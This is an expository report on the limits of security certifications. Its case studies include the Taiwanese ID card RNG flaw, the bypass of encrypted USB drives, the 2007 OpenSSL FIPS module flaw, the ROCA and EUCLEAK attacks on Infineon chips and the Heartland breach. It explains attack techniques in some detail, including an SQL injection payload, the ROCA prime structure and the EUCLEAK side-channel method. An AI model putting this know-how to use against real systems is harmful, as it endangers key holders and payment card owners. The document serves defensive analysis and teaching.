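Certificates still routinely carry notes of this kind. NIST's *Caveats* explains that "When operated in approved mode" means the module can also run in a non-approved mode, in which it may not achieve the standard's security objectives. A module whose certificate has no such caveat can run only in an approved mode, which is a good reason to prefer it. Under another caveat, a module counts as validated only after the customer has set it up as the security policy specifies. Under a third, there is no assurance of the minimum strength of the module's keys, because their randomness comes from outside the module's boundary.

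The Common Criteria certificate had a similar gap. In its report on the chip, the BSI stated that the developer of the card's software "shall" implement the processing of the random numbers. Nothing enforced this instruction, and the chip kept its certificate whether or not the developer followed it. The card maker, Chunghwa Telecom, did implement the processing, but only in FIPS mode. The assurance from the chip's certificate therefore depended on the card maker implementing the processing, and the assurance from the card's certificate depended on the ministry choosing FIPS mode.

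The wrong mode was only part of the problem, since the cards in FIPS mode used the same chip. FIPS 140-2 required a continuous test that could be as simple as comparing each 16-bit block of random output with the block before. That test would stop a generator that produced only zeros but pass one that repeated 001 forever, because 16 is not a multiple of 3 and each block would start at a different point in the pattern from the one before. The chip maker supplied its own test software, which may have been better, but nobody has published it. Hashing would have hidden the patterns and defeated Coppersmith's method, but it would not have added any randomness, so two cards stuck in the same way could still have made the same prime.

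Bernstein and colleagues found no evidence that either certification had assessed the quality of the generator's design. They recommend that certifications assess it and prohibit error-prone options. When the researchers reported the first 103 keys in April 2012, MOICA replaced only the affected cards. It did not begin contacting 408 registration offices to trace the rest of the batch until the researchers sent a longer list in June 2013.

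### Encrypted USB drives and the program on the host computer

The fault in the Taiwanese cards was inside the certified product. Around the turn of 2010, however, the German security firm SySS opened several encrypted USB drives by attacking a program that ran outside the certified module. The drives, from Kingston, SanDisk and Verbatim, encrypted files in hardware with AES and had FIPS 140-2 Level 2 certificates.

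The owner of such a drive typed a password into a program on the host computer. The program, not the drive, checked the password and, if it was right, sent the drive a string that unlocked it. SySS found that this string was always the same, whatever the password. Its testers wrote a small tool that altered the program in the computer's memory so that it sent the string every time, which unlocked the drive without breaking AES or guessing a password. Kingston asked customers to return the affected drives, and SanDisk and Verbatim issued software updates.

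NIST initially responded that the fault seemed to lie in the software that authorised decryption, not in the module it had certified. This described the certified boundary correctly but somewhat understated the weakness of the drives themselves. A drive that unlocks for anybody who sends one fixed string is insecure, even if the certificate puts the password check outside the module. The position of the boundary also made no difference to people who lost their drives, since their data was exposed either way.

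The boundary causes the same difficulty when a vendor builds a certified module into a larger product. The vendor may advertise the product as "FIPS 140-3 Inside", but NIST warns that there is no assurance that the product uses the module correctly. NIST also advises buyers to ask for a signed letter confirming that the module provides all the cryptography in the product. Such a letter at least rules out a product that includes a certified library but hardly uses it.

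A software example is Heartbleed, a flaw in the OpenSSL encryption library that became public in April 2014. It let attackers read parts of a server's memory, which could include its keys. SafeLogic sold a certified module that OpenSSL could call on for its cryptography. In *SafeLogic Responds to Heartbleed*, Potter (2014) told customers that the flaw was in the OpenSSL code above the module, so it had "no FIPS impact" but did affect security.

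A program's boundary is harder to define than that of a device, which ends at its casing. Cryptography Engineering's *OpenSSL and NSS are FIPS 140 certified. Is the Internet safe now?* describes how vendors apply rules meant for hardware to software. At higher levels, for example, operators may enter keys only in encrypted form. This makes sense when a key travels down a cable to a sealed box, but in software it can mean that one process encrypts a key just so that another process on the same machine can decrypt it.

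### Windows 2000 and its assumed surroundings

Common Criteria certificates also depend on assumptions unrelated to the product's code. In October 2002 Microsoft obtained an EAL4 certificate for Windows 2000. The evaluation used the Controlled Access Protection Profile, which the US National Security Agency wrote for multi-user operating systems.

This profile assumed a "non-hostile and well-managed user community". It covered protection against inadvertent or casual attempts to breach security, but expressly excluded determined attacks by hostile and well-funded opponents. It also assumed that every other system the computer communicated with was under the same management and security policy. That could be true on an office network with no outside connection, but not on the internet.

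Jonathan Shapiro, a computer scientist at Johns Hopkins University, turned these assumptions into advice for owners in his essay *Understanding the Windows EAL4 Evaluation* (2003). On his reading, they should not connect the computer to the internet or use e-mail, they should install software only if they trusted its developer completely, and they would have no protection if an employee turned against them. He thought the evaluators had given good grounds for believing that Windows 2000 met a set of requirements, but that the requirements were inadequate.

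Shapiro was right that most owners could learn little from the certificate, although his list is deliberately blunt and the profile did not forbid e-mail. In August 2003 the Blaster worm spread across the internet through a flaw in a network service of Windows 2000 and Windows XP. Someone releasing a worm is neither a cooperative user nor under the same management, so the attack did not contradict anything the evaluators had certified.

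Microsoft sold Windows 2000 mainly to people who would use it in conditions that its protection profile assumed would not occur. The profile assumed that there were no hostile strangers on the network, and by 2002 hardly any buyer could meet that condition. An evaluation has to make some assumptions, because no operating system can protect itself from every administrator or from everyone with physical access to the machine. Buyers can meet some of these assumptions, for example by locking the server room. The profile was also public, so a careful buyer could have read it.

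### When a patch costs a product its certificate

A customer can usually switch a mode back or move a server into a locked room. Versions are a harder problem because customers have to change them to stay secure. A FIPS certificate applies only to the exact version listed in its entry, and a yearly PCI assessment similarly describes a firm on only one date.

Allison, in *What the FIPS 140-2 sunset means for DoD contractors on Enterprise Linux*, points out that a routine Linux update can move a library past its certified version. The usual command for checking FIPS mode still reports that the mode is on, because it does not look up certificates. Allison's employer sells Linux releases that stay at certified versions, so it has a commercial interest in this warning, but the warning follows directly from NIST's rules.

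On 29 November 2007, the OpenSSL project disclosed a flaw in version 1.1.1 of its validated module. A coding error in a FIPS self-test made the random number generator keep the key and seed from its last test instead of collecting fresh ones, so its output was far more predictable than it should have been. Steve Marquess of the Open Source Software Institute wrote that the developers could not patch the flaw in the usual way, in an explanation that Metzger (2007) forwarded to a mailing list for cryptographers in *Flaws in OpenSSL FIPS Object Module*.

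Under FIPS 140-2, each algorithm had its own boundary, as did the whole module, and changes inside an algorithm's boundary took much more time and effort to approve. The developers could have worked around the security flaw outside the algorithm boundaries. But the module also had a bug in a self-test that FIPS required. This second bug was harmless to security, but the developers could fix it only inside an algorithm's boundary. NIST and its Canadian partner insisted on having both corrections together, which delayed the security fix.

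Patches for both bugs already existed. LinuxSecurity's *OpenSSL Encryption Issues* quotes Marquess explaining that anyone who applied them to the validated version without prior approval could no longer call the result validated. He hoped approval might take as little as a couple of weeks, but Linux Today's *When Worlds Collide*, written after a conversation with him, reported that the procedures could take four to six months.

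Meanwhile the authorities declared the generator non-compliant. Almost every cryptographic program needs random numbers, so in practice this revoked the whole certificate. NIST's *Non-Compliance update to Certificate #733* (2007) is dated 30 November, one day after the disclosure. The authorities deserve some credit for acting quickly, because a certificate that stayed valid would have misled buyers. Until they approved a new version, however, an agency could run either the patched library or the flawed one, but neither was certified.

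The duty to use certified firmware can also conflict with the duty to fix flaws quickly. Certificate authorities, which vouch for the identity of websites, keep their most important keys in hardware security modules, devices built to prevent anyone from copying a key. In *HSM FIPS validation and critical vulnerabilities*, Aas (2016), who directed the large free certificate authority Let's Encrypt, asked the industry's standards body what an authority should do if the latest validated firmware had a critical flaw and the only fix was an uncertified version. As he read the rules, authorities had to use validated firmware but also address critical vulnerabilities within 96 hours. The only solution he saw was to document that other controls prevented an attack. He disliked this because an authority could use the same excuse for any machine that was not directly on the internet.

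### How long a new certificate takes

NIST's queue moves much more slowly than Aas's 96 hours. The Masaryk University project keeps a history of the queue, and sec-certs' *Intel FNIC Control Plane Cryptographic Module* follows one Intel product through it:

| Stage | Days |
|---|---|
| Waiting for a review | 250 |
| Under review | 50 |
| Laboratory answering questions | 40 |
| Authorities considering the answers | 1 |

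The module was on the list by 7 June 2025 and reached the final stage on 14 May 2026, at least 341 days later. For nearly three-quarters of that time its review had not begun.

The queue seems to have shortened since then. FedRAMP (2026), the US programme that reviews the security of cloud services for federal agencies, counted 285 modules in active review in July 2026 and another 234 in laboratory testing. The list that NIST updated on 30 November had 181. The two counts may not cover exactly the same stages. But of the 13 modules publicly listed that day as pending review, nine had entered that stage within the previous five weeks. The other four were SK hynix storage drives that had been there since 2025. The reviewers may not have caused that long wait, because the drives' laboratories may not have paid NIST's fee yet.

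Modules can also be delayed later in the process. On the same date, a security module from Entrust had been under review since 30 July, and a Cisco router module had been waiting for its laboratory's answers since 29 January. These figures exclude the testing before the laboratory submits its report. They also may not apply to every patch, because NIST lists only full submissions and updates there and handles some smaller changes through other procedures.

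According to NIST, the authorities can shorten the review by issuing an interim validation, for which they check only that the laboratory's report is complete. The module goes onto the Active list with an earlier expiry date, and the vendor can extend the certificate to five years by submitting a follow-up report for a proper review. Buyers get a current module sooner, but for a time they rely much more heavily on the laboratory.

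### The retirement of FIPS 140-2

The backlog mattered more than usual in 2026 because every remaining FIPS 140-2 certificate, however recent, was due to move to the Historical list after 21 September. Vendors had known this for years, and NIST's *FIPS 140-3 Transition Effort* shows that new submissions under the old standard had ended by April 2022. Even so, many vendors still had a successor in the queue in the summer of 2026.

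A module can become Historical without anyone having found a flaw in it. A module that was active on 21 September and Historical the next day contained the same code on both days. NIST also says the change from FIPS 140-2 to FIPS 140-3 involved few major technical requirements, so the older standard was not radically weaker. NIST discourages using Historical modules in new systems but still supports buying them for existing ones. Revocation is much more serious, because a vendor may no longer cite a revoked certificate.

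A Historical module is not known to be safe either. According to NIST's *Validated Modules*, these certificates do not reflect the latest guidance and may no longer correctly describe how to use the module in FIPS mode. A module can also become Historical because NIST has withdrawn approval from a method it uses, or because it depends on another module whose certificate has expired. The status alone does not show whether a module uses outdated cryptography or is merely old.

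A module's status can change while its code stays the same. According to NIST's *Archived Notices*, at the end of 2017 the agency stopped allowing certain older ways of encrypting one key with another and moved active modules that used them to the Historical list. For six months, vendors could deal with this by submitting a new security policy and certificate "without any module changes", so the status of the same software could change twice.

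FedRAMP offered three options to cloud providers whose new module was still in the queue. They could switch to a different module that already had a FIPS 140-3 certificate, stay on the Historical one, or move early to the uncertified successor. FedRAMP told providers to record either of the last two as an open vulnerability, although neither necessarily involves a known weakness. It declined to help them choose. For military contractors, Allison gives 10 November 2026 as the start of enforcement for a set of defence rules that require validated cryptography. He expects auditors to question Historical certificates, which may push contractors to replace modules that work well.

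### For and against strict version control

Tying a certificate to an exact version causes delays, but there are good reasons to do it. If a certificate automatically covered every later release, a vendor could have a careful version examined and then sell a less careful one. The vulnerable releases of ScreenOS show why a certificate for an earlier version should not reassure anyone about later code. Naming the version also lets buyers check whether their product matches the public entry.

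Small, well-meant changes can also do great damage. In 2006 a maintainer of Debian, a popular version of Linux, removed some code from OpenSSL because a testing tool had flagged it. That code had supplied nearly all the randomness, so for almost two years Debian computers chose each type of key from only about 32,000 possibilities. A rule against unapproved changes would have kept this edit out of a validated module, at least until someone had reviewed it. A laboratory might still have missed the mistake, since known-answer tests supply their own seed.

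But an old version has known flaws that attackers can read about. Unmitigated Risk's *Why FIPS 140 Means Running Old Code* complains that owners of hardware security modules are at best years behind on fixes, and that vendors keep the firmware secret, so nobody outside can check what is in it. It still values these devices because they keep keys from leaving the hardware and force owners to think about key management. It objects to freezing the software, and owners could have the benefits of the hardware without that.

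American policy has moved towards patching. In a policy written in consultation with NIST, FedRAMP (2025) told cloud providers that it generally prefers a patched module without a certificate to a validated one with known vulnerabilities, even though NIST officially treats unvalidated cryptography as plaintext. FedRAMP reasons that the risk from a known flaw can outweigh the assurance that validation provides, especially when the patched module is based on a validated one.

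FedRAMP allows exceptions. A provider may be safer with the validated version if it has already blocked the known flaw by other means. It should also consider how mature the new cryptographic code is and whether FIPS testing might uncover weaknesses in it. Many updates add a feature or adapt the software to a new machine without changing the tested cryptography, and FedRAMP expects these to increase assurance overall. When an update does change the cryptography, FedRAMP still generally favours it over a version with known defects, but strongly prefers algorithms that have passed NIST's tests. Vendors can automate those tests and run them for every release.

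This seems a better compromise than freezing the code or letting certificates cover new versions indefinitely. A provider that follows the updates must keep evidence that each new major version goes to NIST within six months of its release, so an independent examination still takes place, but later. Until then, customers use cryptographic code that no laboratory has examined. Accepting that risk would clearly have been right in the OpenSSL case of 2007, when the validated code had a serious flaw and a patch was ready, but wrong with an edit like Debian's.

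FedRAMP kept this approach in *Cryptographic Module Use* (2026), which lets providers protect federal data with either a validated module or a later update of one, even in Class D, where the rule is mandatory. However, if an update adds an algorithm that the validated version did not have, FedRAMP does not count the new algorithm as covered, because no laboratory has validated it in that module.

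## What a high Common Criteria assurance level does and does not establish

Taiwan's identity cards failed partly because the ministry issued some of them in a mode that their certificate did not cover. In two later cases, both involving the German manufacturer Infineon, the fault was in certified code that ran as its developer intended. Evaluators had examined the chips running it at some of the highest Common Criteria levels. Infineon's security chips are used in identity cards, laptops and login keys. The two cases are a good test of how much a buyer can infer from a label such as "EAL6+".

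### Depth of examination and strength of protection

The assurance level indicates how thoroughly the evaluators examined the product, not how secure it is. Vendors of smart cards and similar chips usually aim for EAL4 to EAL6 with some extra requirements. The evaluators study the design and code, repeat some of the developer's tests and add their own. They may also inspect the sites where the vendor develops and makes the chip. From EAL5 upwards, the developer must describe the design in a stricter notation than ordinary prose, which makes gaps easier to spot.

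One part of the assurance catalogue, vulnerability analysis (AVA_VAN), deals directly with attackers. Evaluators look for weaknesses and try to exploit them, and the five AVA_VAN levels set how capable an attacker the product must resist. EAL4 normally includes AVA_VAN.3, EAL5 includes AVA_VAN.4, and EAL6 and EAL7 include AVA_VAN.5. A vendor can also raise the AVA_VAN level without raising the EAL, so an "EAL4+" chip with AVA_VAN.5 has had to withstand stronger attacks than a plain EAL5 chip, although its label looks weaker.

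Even AVA_VAN.5 applies only to what the security target covers. For example, BSI (2024) certified an Infineon controller at EAL6 with an added requirement on how the developer fixes flaws. The controller's functions were those of a protection profile for security chips "plus product specific extensions". A buyer has to read the security target to find out whether those extensions include particular software, such as the key-generation library.

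### How evaluators score an attack

Smart card evaluators score each attack by how much effort it takes. ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, describes the method in a draft guide, *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025). Its web page for the guide, *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards* (2024), now lists a final version dated 16 December 2025 as the applicable one. May 2026 slides from GlobalPlatform (2026), an industry association for secure chips, show the same score ranges as the draft.

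The evaluators award points for six factors: the time an attack takes, the attacker's skill, inside knowledge of the design, the number of devices needed, the equipment, and any special test samples. Equipment costing up to €10,000 normally counts as standard, and equipment costing more than €200,000 as bespoke. Test samples matter because a laboratory may have a version of the chip with some protections switched off or with a known key. A real attacker would have to steal such a chip or do without it.

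They count most of these factors twice. The first count, for identification, covers the work of devising the attack and showing that it succeeds. The second, for exploitation, covers the work of a different attacker who follows written instructions to repeat it on another device. An attack that took a year to devise may take an afternoon to repeat once someone has published a script. The general Common Criteria method does not separate the two counts, but ENISA considers the distinction essential for smart cards.

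The sum of both counts determines the result:

| Score of the easiest attack | Attacker the product resists | AVA_VAN level that requires this |
|---|---|---|
| 0–15 | No rating | None |
| 16–20 | Basic | 1 and 2 |
| 21–24 | Enhanced-basic | 3 |
| 25–30 | Moderate | 4 |
| 31 or more | High | 5 |

A chip fails AVA_VAN.5 if the laboratory finds a workable attack that scores 30 or less, but it can pass with a known attack that scores 31. A pass therefore means competent evaluators looked for attacks for a limited time and found none that scored 30 or less.

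ENISA suggests about three person-months of testing for a new chip, and one to three for a product built on a certified chip. Evaluators often estimate the points for exploitation instead of carrying out the whole attack. The developer can challenge their figures before certification, and if the two sides cannot agree, the certification body decides.

### ROCA and the shortage of primes

The first flaw, ROCA, became public in 2017. *The Return of Coppersmith's Attack*, by Nemec, Sys and colleagues, showed that Infineon's library chose the secret primes in RSA keys from far too small a pool. Devices with the library held certificates under FIPS 140-2 and under Common Criteria at EAL5+.

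Finding large primes is slow work for a smart card, because the chip has to try one random number after another until it hits a prime. Infineon probably wanted to save time by trying only numbers that no small prime divides. All the primes from its library had this form:

```
p = k × M + (65537^a mod M)
```

M is the product of the first few dozen primes (or more, for long keys) and is the same for all keys of similar length. "Mod M" means the remainder after division by M. Only k and a were random, and they were short. In a 512-bit key, each prime has 256 bits, but k contributes only 37 random bits and a only 62. This cut the pool from about 2²⁵⁶ numbers to 2⁹⁹.

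The researchers had no access to the library's code. They became suspicious because, in a large collection of keys, those from Infineon's chips left some remainders too often when divided by small primes. They then worked out the formula from keys they had generated on the chips and exported.

A small example shows how the pattern gets into the public key, which contains only the product of the two primes. Let M be 2 × 3 × 5 × 7 = 210. A prime above 7 can leave any of 48 remainders when divided by 210, but a power of 65537 can leave only twelve: 1, 17, 47, 79, 83, 109, 121, 143, 151, 167, 169 and 173. Suppose a card picks these two primes:

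```
p = 3 × 210 + 17 = 647
q = 2 × 210 + 79 = 499
N = 647 × 499 = 322,853 = 1,537 × 210 + 83
```

The remainder of N is 83, which is also on the list, because multiplying two powers of 65537 gives another power of 65537. With an M this small, one in four ordinary keys would have a remainder on the list by chance, compared with about one in 2¹⁵⁴ for the real M used with 512-bit keys. The test takes microseconds and needs only the public key. Nemec and colleagues used it to identify all of three million vulnerable keys, with no false positives among a million keys from OpenSSL.

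The formula also helps an attacker find the primes. She guesses a, which gives her the remainder, and then calculates k with Coppersmith's method, which had already broken some of the Taiwanese keys. There are too many values of a to try them all, but Coppersmith's method needs only about half the bits of a prime, and M supplied many more than that. So the researchers replaced M with one of its smaller divisors, which left far fewer values to guess.

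The researchers estimated that breaking a key on rented Amazon computers would cost at most $76 for 1024 bits and $40,305 for 2048 bits, and half as much on average. They had broken randomly chosen 1024-bit keys. They extrapolated the 2048-bit estimate after testing the method on 24 keys chosen because they would be quick to break. Keys of 4096 bits remained far too hard to break.

Estonia was unusual in letting people look up citizens' public keys online. The researchers checked a random sample of about 10% of citizens and found vulnerable 2048-bit keys on more than half of the ordinary identity cards. Every sampled card belonging to an e-resident, a foreigner with an Estonian digital identity, also had vulnerable keys. Mobile phone keys were not affected. The researchers concluded that at least hundreds of thousands of Estonian keys were vulnerable. An attacker could have forged a cardholder's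 digital signature for about $20,000 on average, in a system that people used for tax forms, company business and voting. In November 2017 the Estonian authorities suspended the affected certificates until the holders had replaced their keys.

The flaw reached well beyond Estonia, and the researchers estimated that it affected tens of millions of devices or more. In about a quarter of the 41 laptop models they tested, the trusted platform module (TPM), a chip that guards a computer's cryptographic keys, produced vulnerable keys. *Public disclosure*, the announcement by Masaryk University's cryptography centre, CRoCS, reports that Microsoft, Google, HP, Lenovo and Fujitsu had already released updates or guidance.

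### EUCLEAK and the time a division takes

An attacker could exploit ROCA remotely, whereas the second flaw requires physical access to the chip. In *EUCLEAK*, Roche (2024) extracted a secret key from a YubiKey 5Ci, a small Yubico device that people plug in to prove their identity to a website. With that key, an attacker can make a copy of the device that works for one account.

The YubiKey proves its identity by signing a challenge from the website with a method called ECDSA. For each signature, the chip picks a fresh random number k and calculates:

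```
s = k⁻¹ × (h + r × d) mod N
```

The numbers r and s form the signature, h is a digest of the message, N is a public constant and d is the private key. The inverse of k, written k⁻¹, is the number that leaves a remainder of 1 when multiplied by k and divided by N. The chip must keep k secret, because anyone who learns it for even one signature can rearrange the formula to get d.

Infineon's code calculated the inverse with an extended form of Euclid's algorithm, the same repeated division that finds a prime shared by two RSA keys. The number and length of the steps depend on the secret. With N = 17, for example, the divisions for the secrets 5 and 11 are:

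```
Secret 5                 Secret 11
17 = 3 × 5 + 2           17 = 1 × 11 + 6
 5 = 2 × 2 + 1           11 = 1 ×  6 + 5
 2 = 2 × 1 + 0            6 = 1 ×  5 + 1
                          5 = 5 ×  1 + 0
```

Anyone who knows that the multipliers on the left were 3, 2 and 2 can work back up the column and recover the 5. Roche held a probe near the chip and recorded its electromagnetic emissions, which showed how long parts of each division took. These timings did not give him the multipliers directly, but they narrowed the possibilities enough for a computer to search them.

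To protect this calculation from attack, Infineon's code first multiplied k by a random mask, so that an eavesdropper would learn only the masked value. But the mask was only 32 bits long, while k had up to 256 bits, so once Roche had the masked value, he could find the mask by a quick search.

He needed a practice device because a YubiKey never reveals its private keys, so he could not have checked his guesses on one. He bought a cheap smart card from Feitian that used a similar Infineon chip and let him load his own keys. After working out the attack on the card, he recorded 200 signatures on the YubiKey and selected six for analysis, five of which gave him the key.

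The recording takes a few minutes, and Roche estimated that an attacker would need the device for less than an hour. She would have to cut open the plastic case and repair it so that the owner would not notice, which Roche did not attempt. His analysis then took about a day, mostly manual work that he thought a program could do. The equipment cost about €10,000. He also used an oscilloscope worth about €30,000, but believed that a cheaper one would have been enough. The attacker also needs the victim's password if the website asks for one, and has to repeat the measurements for every account.

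With ENISA's points, it is possible to make a rough estimate of how the attack would score. The choices here are mostly generous to the chip, and they are not an official rating:

| Factor | Identification | Exploitation |
|---|---|---|
| Time | More than four months: 6 | Less than a week: 4 |
| Skill | Expert: 5 | Expert: 4 |
| Inside knowledge | None: 0 | None: 0 |
| Number of devices | Fewer than ten: 0 | Fewer than ten: 0 |
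| Equipment | Specialised: 3 | Specialised: 4 |
| Test samples | Little-known substitute on sale: 2 | Not applicable |
| Total | 16 | 12 |

The sum is 28, so a chip with this weakness should not have passed AVA_VAN.5. The score also falls once the attack is public. *Adventures in EM Side-channel Attacks* (Kondziela, 2025) describes how the security firm NCC Group replicated the attack in two weeks in late 2024. If identification takes less than a month and everybody knows which practice card to buy, the sum drops to 23, which is too low even for AVA_VAN.4. An unchanged chip can therefore stop meeting its assurance level because attackers have learned something new.

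Roche found that the vulnerable code had gone through about 80 evaluations between 2010 and 2024, at AVA_VAN.4 for TPMs and AVA_VAN.5 for the other chips. He demonstrated the full attack on the Feitian card and the YubiKey. For two newer Infineon products, including a TPM, he showed only that the calculation looked the same from outside. He suspects, however, that every chip running Infineon's library was vulnerable.

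### Why the evaluations missed the flaws

Secrecy is one possible explanation. Nemec and colleagues write that Infineon supplied its RSA library only as compiled code, "even for certification". But Roche assumes that the laboratory can read the source code. Both could be right if the laboratory that evaluates the chip sees the source code, while the developers and evaluators of products built on the chip do not.

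Secrecy made the work harder for outsiders, but it is a weaker excuse for a laboratory that could read the code. This is especially true of ROCA, because the evaluators could have read the formula for the primes. A laboratory without the code could still have generated many keys and looked for patterns, as the researchers did.

The 80 evaluations were hardly 80 independent attempts to break the inversion code, because evaluations reused earlier results. Roche's detailed count comes to 77 certificates for only 19 chip models, which means that many of them renewed or extended an earlier certificate. One German laboratory, TÜVIT, performed all of these evaluations, and outsiders do not know how often its staff re-examined the code.

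The same thing happens when a card maker builds a product on a certified chip. The product's evaluators take the chip's properties from the earlier evaluation, and ENISA tells them not to use special test samples to repeat that work. The rule saves a lot of money, since hundreds of products may use the same chip, but a mistake in the first evaluation can carry over into all the later ones.

Evaluators also work from lists of known attacks. ENISA's guide has a catalogue that they must consider for every product, although it also encourages laboratories to look for new attacks. The 2013 edition, Common Criteria's *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards*, acknowledges contributions from card vendors, evaluation laboratories and five governments' security agencies. In slides about an older version of the scoring, the French laboratory CESTI LETI said that products at the top level must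 be secure, which it explained as "Resistant to known attacks".

This seems the best explanation for EUCLEAK. As far as Roche knew, nobody had published an attack of this kind on the ordinary version of Euclid's algorithm, and some cryptographers considered it safe. An evaluator may have seen that the timing varied and decided that the mask made it harmless. Roche himself gave up in the summer of 2023, after his first version of the attack failed, and resumed only in 2024. His project lasted two years, with long breaks, and a laboratory with three person-months might well have stopped too. However, a variable-time calculation on a secret number is a classic warning sign, and Roche was surprised to see one in such a chip.

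The explanation fits ROCA less well, because cryptographers had known for years that predictable primes make RSA keys insecure. Bernstein and colleagues had published the Taiwanese case in 2013.

### The defence and the new certificates

Infineon responded to EUCLEAK mainly with a technical fix. By July 2024 it had lengthened the mask to match the size of k, and it offered Roche a TPM with the new code. He declined because he could not verify the change without the source code, and he left the verification to the certification laboratory. Roche noted in the conference talk *EUCLEAK* (2025) that Infineon had neither confirmed nor denied that all its chips were affected, and that it had still made no public statement by March 2025.

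According to heise online's *Yubikey cloning attack*, the BSI investigated and concluded that the attack did not work on identity cards, passports or residence permits used in Germany. Some of these contain Infineon chips, but none uses Infineon's own cryptographic library with them. The BSI's conclusion is consistent with Roche's findings, because he had traced the flaw to the library and had not tested any identity documents.

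Yubico told customers that the risk was low. It had replaced Infineon's library with its own in May 2024, but owners of older YubiKeys cannot update them, and some told heise online that the company had refused to exchange theirs. Roche largely agrees that the risk is low. He advises people to keep using a vulnerable YubiKey, because these devices mainly protect against fake login pages, and a thief needs skill and equipment as well as the device.

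That is sound advice for owners, but it does not excuse the evaluations, because AVA_VAN.5 is meant to cover skilled attackers who have good equipment and physical possession of the chip.

Recertification fixed part of the problem. heise online's *EUCLEAK* reports that the BSI issued new certificates for three Infineon TPMs with corrected software and was still analysing other products. The German security consultancy Secorvo (2024) dates these certificates to October 2024 and adds that most potentially affected manufacturers had not disclosed whether their products were vulnerable. In his talk, Roche listed corrected versions of the library for Infineon's newer chip families but none for the oldest, which the YubiKey 5 uses.

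That oldest family received a new certificate on 3 July 2024, while Roche's findings were still confidential. The certificate was accurate because it no longer covered any of the cryptographic libraries, including the faulty code. But a buyer who looked only at the assurance level would have had no reason to suspect a problem.

### American profiles and European duties

The United States has largely abandoned assurance levels. Starting in 2009, its certification scheme, the National Information Assurance Partnership, moved to approved protection profiles for each type of product. It now demands exact conformance, which means the security target must include every mandatory requirement of the profile, may choose among the options the profile offers, and cannot add anything else. Evaluators follow test instructions for that type of product, such as the ND iTC's instructions for network devices.

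This makes certificates much easier to compare, because two firewalls that pass have met the same core requirements and undergone the same tests. A vendor can no longer earn an impressive level for a narrow set of claims. But the search for unknown flaws is shallower. A typical American profile requires only AVA_VAN.1 for vulnerability analysis, which mainly means looking for publicly known weaknesses and testing whether a basic attacker could exploit them. That would not have uncovered ROCA or EUCLEAK before researchers published them.

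Exact conformance is more useful after a flaw has been discovered. Testing a key for the ROCA flaw takes microseconds, and once a profile includes that test, every product later evaluated against that profile has to pass it. Measuring electromagnetic emissions is much harder to turn into a routine pass-or-fail check, and profiles for software and network equipment generally leave out physical attacks.

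The European Union has kept the assurance levels and the scoring. Its scheme, the EUCC, rests on Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/482 and has been taking over from the national schemes since February 2025. It issues certificates at two levels, "substantial" for AVA_VAN.1 and 2, and "high" for AVA_VAN.3 to 5. The larger change concerns what happens after certification. A vendor that holds a certificate must:

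- publish a way for outsiders to report vulnerabilities
- analyse any potential vulnerability in the product, including its attack score where relevant
- report to the certification body if the flaw probably affects the product's conformity
- warn the holders of other certificates that depend on the product
- propose a remedy, which the certification body reviews

The certification body withdraws a certificate if a flaw makes the certificate's claim false and the vendor cannot fix it. If only a stronger attacker than the certificate covers could exploit the flaw, the certificate can remain valid.

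In the EUCLEAK case, Roche contacted Infineon, Yubico, Feitian and the German and French authorities himself. The BSI told heise online that manufacturers using certified products inform their own customers "if necessary". The EUCC clearly requires the chip maker to warn certificate holders further down the chain, but not companies whose products have no certificate. The vendor also makes the first assessment of its own flaw, and it has an interest in a high attack score.

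Neither reform gives evaluators more time to look for new kinds of attack. The European duties still seem the better response to cases like these two, because independent researchers found both flaws years after certification. But the duties cannot fix devices already in use. A YubiKey with the old library, for example, remains vulnerable even if someone withdraws the chip's certificate.

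## PCI DSS compliance and the firms that were breached

A firm changes every day, unlike a YubiKey, which changes little after it leaves the factory. Staff install software, open network connections for suppliers and forget to delete old accounts. A PCI DSS assessor sees only part of this, once a year. The card processor Heartland Payment Systems and the retailer Target both passed their assessments before attackers stole the details of tens of millions of payment cards from them. The card industry argues that breached firms like these were not compliant at the time of the attack.

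### Three meanings of "compliant"

People call a firm compliant in three situations. It may have passed its latest assessment. It may have every applicable requirement in place on a given day, whether or not anyone checks. Or investigators acceptable to the card brands may have concluded that the firm was compliant when it was breached.

A PCI DSS assessment and a later breach investigation can reach different conclusions about the same firm, as a car's yearly inspection and a crash investigation can about the same car. Suppose a car passes its inspection in April, and in October its brakes fail and it hits a wall. The investigator may find that the brake pads wore out over the summer, so the April inspection was correct but out of date. Or she may find a brake hose that had been cracked for years, which means the inspector should have failed the car. She also has an advantage over the inspector,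 because she knows that the brakes failed and can start there.

### Heartland Payment Systems

Heartland handled about 4.2 billion card transactions a year, passing payments from more than 250,000 businesses to Visa, Mastercard and the other networks. In January 2009 it announced that intruders had been inside its processing system. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trustwave Sued by Insurers Following Heartland Breach* puts the loss at around 100 million card numbers.

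The best account of the attack is Cheney (2010), in *Heartland Payment Systems*, a Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia paper based on a workshop with the company's chief executive, Robert Carr. The intruders got in through a web form whose code was eight years old, using a method called SQL injection. It works on forms that paste whatever a visitor types into a database command. A form that looks up clients by surname might build this command:

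```
SELECT * FROM clients WHERE surname = 'Jones'
```

A visitor who types `x' OR 'a'='a` instead of a name turns it into this:

```
SELECT * FROM clients WHERE surname = 'x' OR 'a'='a'
```

The letter a always equals itself, so the database returns every client. On some systems, longer inputs of the same kind can change the data or run programs. Programmers prevent this by making the database treat the input only as text. PCI DSS already required them to guard against such flaws.

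Heartland's form gave the intruders access only to its corporate network, which was separate from its payment network. They spent almost six months trying to cross into the payment network while hiding from several antivirus products. They then installed a sniffer, a program that copies data as it travels through a network, and collected card numbers, expiry dates and some cardholders' names.

Heartland had passed its last assessment in April 2008, as the company confirmed in *Statement from Heartland Payment Systems* (Dissent, 2009). A Heartland spokesperson told Digital Transactions, a payments trade magazine, that the assessor was the security company Trustwave. According to Dark Reading's *Insurers Sue Trustwave for $30M Over '08 Heartland Data Breach*, a later lawsuit dated the SQL injection to 24 July 2007 and the planting of malware to 14 May 2008. Cheney gives late 2007 for the injection.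 By either account, the intruders were already in the corporate network when Trustwave approved the company, and the faulty form had been there for years.

Carr acknowledged that assessors had certified Heartland several times while the flaw in its web form was present. The usual explanation for a breach at a certified firm, that its defences slipped after the assessor left, therefore does not apply to this flaw. The assessors may have missed it because their scope was too narrow. Any system that could affect the security of card data should be in scope, but an assessor who accepts that the corporate network is separate may never look at a web form on it. Carr later advised firms to give their auditors a wide enough scope to catch an attack route like this one.

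The flaw was also harder to find than it sounds. Heartland's own audits had missed it, and the specialist investigators it had to hire after the breach took six weeks to identify the cause, even though they knew there was one.

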